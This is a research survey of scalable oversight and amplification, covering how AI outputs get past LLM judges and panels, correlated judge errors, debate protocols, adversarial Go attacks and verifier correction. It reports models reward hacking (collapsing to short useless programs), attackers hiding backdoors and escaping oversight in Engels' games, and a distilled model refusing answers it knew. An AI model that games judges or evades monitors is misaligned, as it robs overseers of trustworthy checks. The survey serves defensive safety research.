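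*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) tested whether answers optimized against one judge also fool others. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model answered school mathematics problems without writing out its reasoning, judged its own answers and trained on those verdicts. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72 to 94 percent, while its accuracy stayed at about 20 percent. Llama and Gemma judges not used in the training also accepted more of the wrong answers. A panel that required all three model families to agree accepted 44 percent of wrong answers before training and 55 percent afterwards.

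The panel was poor to begin with, and suppressing the model's reasoning made the test harsh. With written reasoning and a base accuracy of 84 percent, the judge overstated accuracy by less than 9 points. Transfer also varies between judges. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) reports that answers optimized against two Qwen judges partly fooled a Llama judge, while answers optimized against a third, weaker judge hardly did. Still, Zhou's result shows that a search can get past every member of a panel without targeting them all. Zhou found the same pattern without training, when the system kept the best of many answers.

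### How often language models err together

If every node is a copy of one model, their blind spots may overlap almost completely whenever they see the same input. Designers could use different models instead, but these also share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models and about 14,000 questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent by chance. On the other, with 349 models, they did so 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies.

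Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models with a measure that corrects for accuracy. It has the form

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement).

For example, two independent judges that are each right 90 percent of the time on yes-or-no questions will agree 82 percent of the time, because both are right on 81 percent and both wrong on 1 percent. If they actually agree 91 percent of the time, κ is 0.5. The full measure also uses the probability each model assigns to each answer. Goel and colleagues compared only models from different developers and found that κ rose with capability. They don't know why, but harder questions explained little of the increase.

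Studies from 2026 estimate how many independent judges a panel is equivalent to. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models choose the better of two responses. *SynthAVE* (2026) describes a panel that checks labels for online shopping.

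| Panel | Average error correlation | Worth in independent judges |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli: nine models from seven families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE*: 21 combinations of model and prompt | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues: five open models, two prompts each | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues: GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |

When all nine of Kohli's judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time, compared with about 0.02 percent expected for independent judges of the same accuracy. Some of these items are ambiguous, because the "right" answer is whatever most of 100 people chose. But the panel was also equivalent to only two independent judges on a different task, which had definite answers. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more correlated. Kohli estimates that panels of people are equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8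 independent judges on the same items, about twice as many as the models.

The three frontier models in Hossain's study were each right more than 90 percent of the time, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. A panel can still be useful. Their majority vote was right 93.3 percent of the time, and the *SynthAVE* panel beat each of its members. By contrast, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 percent, while the best single model scored 90.5 percent. On 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model was right, but voting could not identify which one.

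These figures probably make a panel inside a tree look better than it is, because the models in all these studies judged fixed questions and nobody was searching for their mistakes. A single average can also mislead. Hossain and colleagues found that when errors are concentrated in a small group of judges, the measured correlation can fall even as the majority becomes less reliable.

### Proposers that share the judge's errors

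A proposer that is a copy of its judge may make exactly the mistakes that the judge misses. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan et al., 2025) studied 37 models on nine sets of problems and measured how much accuracy would improve if a model kept proposing answers until a checker accepted one. The improvement was smallest when a model checked its own answers and largest when the checker came from a different family. Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or from models in the same family.

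Goel and colleagues found that judge models tended to give higher scores to other models that were more similar to them. Nine judges marked the answers of 39 models, and the average correlation between similarity and score was 0.84. Accuracy explained part of this, but a clear relationship remained after they controlled for it. One Qwen judge rated a small Qwen model 71 percent correct and a Llama model 67 percent, although the Llama model had done better on multiple-choice versions of the questions, by 51 percent to 41. The correlation does not prove that similarity caused the higher scores.

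The pattern has exceptions. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of difficult mathematics, Gemini 2.5 Pro was worst at catching errors in its own solutions, but GPT-5 also had the most trouble with Gemini's solutions rather than its own. Some errors by strong models may be subtle enough that any judge would have trouble catching them.

Distillation can then pass a shared blind spot to the next proposer. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained small models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know", with a language model as the judge. One strict judge rejected eleven of twelve correct training answers about the capitals of former states, such as the Roman Empire. On questions it had not been trained on, the trained model then refused to name 98 percent of the former-state capitals it could name before. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't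 know", it answered 94 percent of the refused questions correctly.

Using more judges did not help. When one of four judges from different laboratories rejected a correct answer, at least two of the others usually rejected it too. A majority vote of five judges removed 85 percent of the category from one trained model and 95 percent from another. These judges rejected too much, whereas a search exploits judges that approve too much, but the result shows that a whole panel can pass a shared mistake on to its successor.

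### Tolerating systematic human error

Human evaluators also share biases, which Recchia, Mangat and colleagues describe in *Confirmation Bias* as a source of systematic error in overseeing more capable AI. These biases would be a problem even for a tree that worked perfectly. Geoffrey Irving, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, describes amplification and debate as faster ways to evaluate an enormous computation. Irving notes that if human bias makes the full computation unsafe, the problem exists before either method is used to speed it up.

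*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a 2025 proposal from the institute, describes a debate that tolerates some human errors even if nobody knows where they are. It assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from some distribution μ. One AI, Alice, argues that a claim is true, and another, Bob, argues that it is false. Bob may change the human answers to any set of questions that makes up at most ε of μ. If both play perfectly, Alice wins only if she has an argument that still works whichever set Bob chooses.

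Suppose Alice defends the flimsy bridge by citing its wind-tunnel test. Bob can defeat her case by selecting questions about wind-tunnel tests and rewriting the answers, without having to prove that people misjudge such tests. The case for a sound bridge could also rest on load calculations and the record of similar bridges, so it would survive unless Bob could undermine all three kinds of evidence within his limit.

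Bob's set is far too large to write down, so the proposal is to save a copy of him, called Cliff, at the start and ask Cliff about each question separately, resetting him every time. Developers check that Cliff stays within the limit by sampling questions from μ. Cliff would need to have thought through much of the debate in advance, which could be very hard, according to the proposal.

The choice of μ is a more serious problem. People may be right about 99.9 percent of the questions they normally encounter, but trained debaters could steer towards strange ones. Ten bits of selection are enough to move every question into the remaining 0.1 percent. Developers can see which questions the debaters ask, but they would still have to assume that people answer nearly all of those correctly.

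A commenter asked how to measure ε when nobody knows the right answers. One suggestion was to compare people's answers with those of larger expert teams that have more time. Another was to raise ε until the system stops making progress, then lower it a little. This second method finds the largest error rate the task can tolerate, which may be smaller than people's actual error rate.

The commenter also pointed out that the questions relevant to any one problem may be a tiny fraction of all questions, so Bob could rewrite the answers to all of them. For the bridge, μ would have to cover a much narrower range, perhaps only questions about this design. It is much less plausible that people are right about 99.9 percent of those. The proposal is useful mainly because it rewards arguments with several independent supports, and it offers little protection if people are wrong about a large part of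 the subject.

### Making the errors differ

Using different models gives some protection. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that groups of reward models resisted over-optimization better if their members differed from the start of pretraining than if they differed only in fine-tuning. But even the better groups had errors that all their members shared. In Afrin and Shihab's test on school mathematics, with 32 candidates per problem, panels of five judges chose a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single judges. None of the more elaborate ways of combining the scores clearly beat a plain average.

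Adding weaker models to a panel of strong ones can make it more independent. Hossain and colleagues added five open models to six frontier models, which raised the panel's equivalent number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. The accuracy of its majority vote rose from 90.0 to 91.5 percent on one data set and from 67.3 to 71.3 percent on another. On the first data set, however, the three frontier models from different companies still did better on their own.

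Giving evaluators different information may help more, and it can work even with copies of one model. A copy of the strength node that read the full wind-tunnel report could detect that the test used a different deck. Zhou found a large benefit from controlling when a judge uses the proposed answer. The judge accepted 71.9 percent of wrong answers when told to recompute while looking at the proposed answer, but only 1.2 percent when it had to commit to its own answer first.

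A judge that solves the problem independently and compares answers accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake, so it can't accept wrong answers more often than it makes errors itself. This guarantee is strong for school mathematics but weak for problems the judge usually gets wrong. The method also needs an answer to compare, which open-ended design tasks don't have. Even so, the strength node could estimate the deck's strength from the drawings before it reads the proposer's claims.

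Randomized decomposition, which Christiano suggested as part of meta-execution, would turn some systematic errors into random ones. Suppose the tree wrongly approves the flimsy deck for 20 percent of the possible ways of splitting up the question. If the tree tries nine of them at random and takes the majority verdict, the chance of approval falls to 2 percent. But if the tree wrongly approves the deck for 60 percent of them, the same vote raises the chance of approval to 73 percent.

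The evaluators probably need to differ in more than the wording of their prompts. In Hossain's main data set, judges with different prompt styles shared errors as much as judges with the same style. Splitting a question differently changes each node's input, so it might reduce shared errors, but those experiments did not test it.

All these methods can fail without any sign of trouble inside the tree. Afrin and Shihab prove that judges' scores alone cannot reveal an error that all the judges share. If every judge gives a bridge 90, the scores look the same whether the bridge deserves 90 or every judge has overrated it by 50. Detecting the error takes outside evidence, such as a wind-tunnel test of the deck.

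Checking a few winning designs this way could reveal a common fault, but certifying that the shared error is small takes many more checks. For one mathematics task, Afrin and Shihab found that 80 pairs of answers gave no useful guarantee and estimated that they would need about 100,000, and no city could test that many bridges.

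## Whether more rounds shrink or widen the exploitable gap

Each round of iterated amplification gives the evaluators more capable helpers, which should make them harder to fool if security amplification works. But the proposer has also learned from the winners of earlier searches, so the next search selects among answers that the evaluators already rate highly. The exploitable gap shrinks only if the evaluators improve faster than the search.

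### Two growth rates

Attack complexity and search pressure are both measured in bits, so a designer can subtract one from the other. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the first evaluator has an attack complexity of 27 bits and that each round adds 3 bits, making the evaluator eight times as hard to fool. The first search covers 1,024 candidates, which is 10 bits of search pressure. Each later round adds 4 bits through a new level that keeps the best of 16 answers from the level below. These bits accumulate because distillation turns the answers selected in one round into typical answers in the next. As with quantilizers stacked in a tree, an answer can become up to 16 times as likely at every level.

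| Rounds | Attack complexity | Search, best of 16 per level | Margin | Search, best of 4 per level | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27 | 10 | 17 | 10 | 17 |
| 5 | 42 | 30 | 12 | 20 | 22 |
| 10 | 57 | 50 | 7 | 30 | 27 |
| 17 | 78 | 78 | 0 | 44 | 34 |
| 20 | 87 | 90 | −3 | 50 | 37 |

When the search picks the best of 16 candidates, the evaluator's initial 17-bit margin shrinks by one bit a round and is gone after 17 rounds. When it picks the best of 4, the margin grows by one bit a round.

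Developers might not notice that the margin is shrinking. When the margin is m bits, a blind search finds an attack on roughly one question in 2^m. That is one in 4,096 after five rounds, one in 128 after ten, and most questions after 17. A system that passed its tests in the early rounds could therefore fail badly later, even if nobody changed the method.

The security gain may also shrink with each round. If the first round adds 3 bits, the second 1.5, the third 0.75 and so on, attack complexity never exceeds 33 bits, and even the gentler search overtakes it in the twelfth round.

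A poor evaluator also needs more search to reach the same quality. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (Reddy and Karmakar, 2026) considers the case where scores and true quality are jointly normal with correlation ρ. The selected candidate's average quality is then ρ times what a perfect evaluator would get from the same number of candidates. An evaluator with a correlation of 0.5 has to choose among about 32 candidates to match a perfect evaluator choosing among four, and among roughly 3,000 (more than 11 bits instead of 4) to match one choosing among 16. This relation was only a rough guide in the paper's tests with learned verifiers, one of which did considerably worse than its correlation implied.

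Nobody has measured how many bits a level of meta-execution adds in an amplification tree, how quickly that gain shrinks, how much of it distillation loses, or how much sooner a guided search finds an attack than a blind one. The 27-bit figure is Christiano's intuition about a careful person. Designers control how many candidates the system searches, but competition may limit how low they can set that number.

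### Overseeing a stronger model in steps

Christiano has argued that the overseer never needs to be far behind the AI it oversees. In a 2017 exchange with Yudkowsky, he wrote that before anyone produces an aligned AI with an IQ of 200, they can produce one with an IQ of 199, so the task is to preserve alignment through many small steps. Buck Shlegeris, guessing at Yudkowsky's answer, replied that even the first aligned model might require a dangerously powerful learner, and that somebody who skipped the intermediate models would probably build the strong one first. Christiano thought the first step needed only a subhuman AI similar to those that existed at the time.

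Small steps have a cost of their own, since each is another chance to fail. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, model this trade-off. A trusted "Guard" oversees a somewhat stronger "Houdini", which tries to escape oversight. If the Guard succeeds, that stronger model becomes the Guard for the next step. Both players have Elo ratings, the system used in chess, and the Guard's chance of winning a step is

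1/(1 + 10^((Houdini's rating − Guard's rating)/400)).

All the steps have to succeed, so their probabilities of success multiply. Engels and colleagues assume that a model's rating in an oversight game rises linearly with its general ability, from the point where it cannot play at all to the point where more ability makes no difference.

The next table applies their formula to an invented case. The target is 800 points above the first Guard in general ability, and each point of general ability adds one point to either player's rating in the game. The columns differ in which player has the advantage when both are equal in general ability.

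| Steps | Guard ahead by 400 | Evenly matched | Houdini ahead by 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 25% | 0.8% | 0.01% |
| 4 | 33% | 0.3% | under 0.001% |
| 8 | 27% | 0.03% | under 0.001% |
| 20 | 9% | under 0.001% | under 0.001% |

When the Guard has the advantage, four steps work best, and 20 work no better than one. When the players are evenly matched or Houdini has the advantage, extra steps only reduce the chance of success. Engels and colleagues found this pattern across a wide range of ratings. So Christiano's small steps help only if overseeing a model is easier than evading oversight at the same level of ability.

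They then estimated the ratings from four games between language models. In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a hidden killer. In Debate, a judge hears two models argue opposite sides of a question. In Backdoor Code, one model hides a malicious function in a program and another inspects it. Wargames simulates an AI that tries to escape from a company. At a gap of 400 points in general ability, the estimated chance of successful oversight with the best number of steps was 13.5 percent for Mafia, 51.7 percent for Debate, 10.0 percent for Backdoor Code and 9.4 percent for Wargames. The Debate figure is close to chance, because a judge who picked a side at random would be right half the time.

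Which player benefits more from greater ability also differs between games. In Debate, stronger judges did better, but stronger debaters were no more persuasive. In Backdoor Code, the attacker gained more, because stronger attackers wrote more backdoors that worked. Their working backdoors were no better hidden than those of weaker attackers. This is somewhat reassuring for a tree, where the danger is a proposal that passes inspection.

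These percentages are weak evidence about amplification. Engels and colleagues ran only single steps of oversight and calculated what would happen over several, and they acknowledge that real steps may depend on one another in ways that make errors compound or cancel out. The attackers had been prompted to role-play. More importantly, each inspector or judge was a single model, except in Mafia, where the villagers voted. The calculation therefore leaves out the main effect security amplification is supposed to have, which is to raise the Guard's rating by letting it consult many helpers.

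### Go programs after many rounds

Go programs have gone through many rounds of search and distillation. KataGo, the strongest open-source one, learns from its own search much as AlphaGo Zero did, and it plays far better than any human. Yet *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes trained opponents that beat it. The most effective one lost to human amateurs but won 97 percent of its games against a 2022 version of KataGo. It lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then captured the ring because KataGo did not detect that it was in danger.

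In December 2022, KataGo's developers began using positions of this kind to start 0.08 percent of its training games. KataGo gradually became immune to the original opponent, but the opponent started winning again after more training of its own. Each gain in the opponent's win rate took more computation than before, so *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* raised the possibility that with much more of this training, exploiting KataGo would take too much computation to be practical.

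In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested that hope with nine rounds of attack and defense. In each round, they trained KataGo against the latest attacker, then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo. With a moderate amount of search, KataGo learned to win more than 95 percent of its games against each attacker it had trained against, and it kept its defenses against earlier ones.

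New attackers still beat the final version. The last attacker in the series, trained with 26 percent of the defender's computation, won 42 percent of its games even when KataGo ran 65,536 steps of search per move. Another attacker, trained with less than 5 percent of the defender's computation and without access to the intermediate versions, won 81 percent of its games when KataGo ran 512 steps per move.

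That second attacker won only 4 percent of games when KataGo ran 4,096 search steps, eight times the original 512. Searching before a move is roughly analogous to amplification because it combines many calls to one network, and here the extra search removed most of the weakness. But even 128 times the original search was not enough against the last attacker in the series. The protection that many calls gave over a single call therefore depended heavily on the attack.

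Every attacker in the nine rounds also exploited the same kind of blind spot, involving a ring of stones, with variations that people found minor and could handle easily. In the comments on *Beyond the Board*, a post about the research, a KataGo developer confirmed that the later attack from outside the series was a ring attack too. Tseng and colleagues then trained a Go program using a vision transformer, a different type of neural network. An adapted attacker beat it in 78 percent of games, and even the unmodified 2022 attacker won 2.5 percent. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the cause is self-play, in which a program meets only opponents with its own habits. An amplification tree of copies would have a similar problem.

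Finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as training KataGo to resist them, which is why Tseng and colleagues think training on a much larger and more varied collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program secure. The nine rounds made attacks harder but did not prevent them.

A tree's internal search may be less dangerous than these attackers, which trained for a long time on a single goal and could query KataGo's network without limit. Distillation narrows that difference, because a proposer that learns from each round's winners is also training against the judge. Go is an unusually favorable setting for a defender because the moves are limited, the programs are superhuman, and every game ends with a correct score.

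### What an outside score is worth

Yudkowsky has long argued that this last advantage means Go can't serve as a model for amplification. He imagined a network whose Go moves improve somewhat when it runs longer. A developer trains a second network to reproduce the first one's internal state after 100 steps, runs that for another 200 steps, and repeats the process. If the original network's judgement stops improving at some point, repetition cannot help, because the system settles on its own opinion and nothing outside it shows whether its play is getting better or worse.

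Christiano agreed that amplification cannot do better than letting a person think for as long as they like. He did not consider this a strong objection, because he expected people, even with little time each, to converge eventually on good enough answers. This is reasonable when errors are random and further thought exposes them. The Go programs make it less plausible for systematic errors. Every game they trained on had a correct score, but the blind spot survived because the games rarely reached the positions that would have revealed it.

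Some of Reddy and Karmakar's experiments measure how much outside correction helps an evaluator under pressure. In each of 40 tasks, a search tried to find a program that behaved the same way as a hidden program made of four simple arithmetic operations. A candidate's true quality was the fraction of eight test cases it got right. A learned verifier predicted this fraction from the candidate's operations, without running it. At each of 250 steps, the search tried 16 small changes and moved to the one that scored highest.

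| Verifier | What happened during the search | True quality at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | The verifier never changed | 0.178 |
| Corrected | Every 25 steps, it was retrained on the real results of 25 programs the search had visited | 0.297 |
| Sound | It ran every candidate | 0.869 |

Against the frozen verifier, the search got stuck within about 15 steps on programs that the verifier overrated. Correction raised the final quality by two thirds, and quality was still rising when the search ended, but correction closed only about a sixth of the gap to the sound verifier. A model whose only input is which operations a program contains cannot learn everything about what the program does, however often it is corrected. Similarly, retraining the strength node on what happened to real bridges would have limited benefit if its input were still only a summary.

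A larger replication, with about ten billion possible programs, mostly supported the result. Under three kinds of search, frozen verifiers overrated the search's preferred program by 0.26 to 0.28, while corrected verifiers overrated it by at most 0.04. This held even when the search moved to uncorrected regions after each retraining. In one of the three cases, correction did not improve true quality (0.207 with correction, 0.211 without). Reddy and Karmakar found that the search had kept comparing new candidates with an outdated score, and correction helped once they fixed this.

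In the experiment most relevant to an amplification tree, the researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model to write code, using a learned verifier for the reward. In two of the four versions, they updated the verifier every 25 steps using a tenth of the model's recent programs. They labeled those programs by running them in one version and by asking a language model to judge them in the other.

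| Source of reward | True score at the end of training |
|---|---|
| Frozen verifier | 0.063 |
| Verifier corrected by a language model's judgements | 0.288 |
| Verifier corrected by running programs | 0.397 |
| Running every program | 0.460 |

With the frozen verifier, the true score rose to 0.617 and then collapsed as the model learned to write very short, useless programs. Correction by a judge gave about two thirds of the benefit of correction by real results, although the judge's labels were off by 0.32 on average. This is encouraging because a tree can supply judge correction for questions with no outside answer, and an amplified judge might do better than the single model used here. But the table shows only one training run per method, and the judge-corrected model had also begun to write unusually short programs.

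The experiment also tested whether the verifier's measured error on the checked programs could serve as a warning of reward hacking. Reddy and Karmakar had predicted that the two would rise and fall together, but their rank correlation was only 0.06. Developers who corrected an evaluator this way might hold back the search without being able to tell how close it was to defeating the evaluator.

When checks are limited, which outputs developers check may matter as much as how many. In the small program-writing tasks, checking 150 programs that the verifier had selected made the verifier more reliable under search than checking 1,500 random programs. The advantage disappeared for a weaker verifier judging real code across many problems, and nobody yet knows why. Showing a language-model judge a list of its past mistakes made its scores less accurate, so keeping such a list for a tree's nodes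 to read is not a reliable way to correct their mistakes.

### Whether better models judge better

Without outside results, the evaluators can keep pace only if models get better at judging as they get better at everything else. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests this with proposals for AI safety research, which resemble the open-ended questions amplification is meant for. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5. The test uses 92 pairs of proposals in which the researchers felt confident and the scores differed by at least two points.

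The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60 percent of the pairs, compared with an estimated 77 percent for other human researchers. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, even though both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. With so few pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 points, which is too large to rank the models. Still, there is no sign in the results that judgement improved along with general capability.

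The newsletter writer Zvi reports in *AI #195* that once a shortcut in the test is removed, scores decline over time, especially for OpenAI's models, and eventually fall below chance. A judge that reliably scored below chance would be worse for a tree than random guessing, because it would tend to prefer what experts reject, and a larger search would find proposals that experts liked even less. Zvi suggests another explanation, that the models and the researchers have different philosophies of research, and the test cannot show whose is better.

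The test may understate what models can do. Fable 5 scored 69 percent on pairs of proposals that answered different questions. When both proposals answered the same question, some evidence suggested that models paid too much attention to how closely each one addressed it. One reader of *TASTE* also doubted that the test gave judges enough resources to form a considered opinion. The human researchers, at least, had discussed their disagreements in pairs before settling on their scores.

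That discussion stage, together with a confidence filter, raised the researchers' estimated agreement from 53 to 68 percent. Agreement was measured between people from different conversations, so the increase was not just two people talking each other into the same view. Some of the original disagreements arose because one person had misread a proposal, which is the kind of error that consulting another node in an amplified system should catch.

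A tree's judges may also improve quickly on questions that can be tested and slowly, if at all, on others, while the search would probably improve on both. A model can learn from experimental results, but the value of a safety proposal often depends on forecasts about AI systems that do not exist yet.

### Flaws that cost too much to find

More capable judges would still face a problem that comes from splitting up arguments. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Christiano described obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments for a false conclusion where at least one step is wrong but finding the error would take too much work. Even whoever makes the argument may not know where the error is.

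Suppose, for example, that a proposer claims a very large number is prime. It divides the possible factors into 1,000 ranges and asserts separately that each range contains no factor. A quick test shows that the number is not prime, so at least one of these assertions is false. Finding the false one means finding a factor, which can take vastly more computation than the quick test. An opponent who has to point to a specific error can only guess, and may have a one in 1,000 chance of being right.

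An amplification tree can be misled in the same way without debate. The root gives each of 1,000 nodes one range, and each node reports that its range almost certainly contains no factor. If the root treats these reports as certain, it accepts a false conclusion even though every node was honest and well calibrated. In the bridge example, the argument might be a safety case with 1,000 calculations, one of which is wrong. A judge that checks 100 calculations at random will miss the mistake 90 percent of the time.

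Internal search makes this worse because it removes the arguments whose flaws are easy to find. Suppose a proposer writes 20 such safety cases for unsound bridges, and the judge checks 100 calculations in each. The chance that at least one gets through is almost 100 percent. If the judge checks 900 of the 1,000, the chance is still 88 percent. Another round of amplification lets the judge check more steps, but it also lets the proposer write a longer argument. So evaluators catch a larger share of flaws only if the effort needed to check each step falls faster than arguments get longer.

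In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed prover-estimator debate as a partial solution. One AI, the prover, breaks its claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability instead of having to name the false one. The prover can dispute an estimate as too high or too low, and the debate then moves to the disputed subclaim and continues until it reaches something a person can judge.

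In the arithmetic example, the estimator can assign each range a 99.9 percent chance of containing no factor. The prover can't locate the factor either, so it has no good way to challenge any particular estimate. But if the estimates were independent, the chance that none of the 1,000 ranges contained a factor would be only 37 percent, so the argument would not establish its conclusion. An honest estimator can therefore resist an obfuscated argument with about as much computation as the prover used to make it.

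The guarantee requires honest arguments to be stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims do not change the conclusion. Otherwise, an estimator could defeat a true claim by lowering every estimate slightly. A correct proof with 1,000 essential steps is unstable, because lowering each step from 100 to 99.9 percent lowers the probability of the whole proof to about 37 percent. The method thus protects the judge partly by giving up on true answers supported only by such long chains, which may include the answers to some hard questions. Nobody knows how often a stable argument exists, or whether training would lead the prover to find it.

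Prover-estimator debate also assumes that people judge the simplest subclaims correctly, so a prover can still win by steering the debate towards subclaims that they all misjudge.
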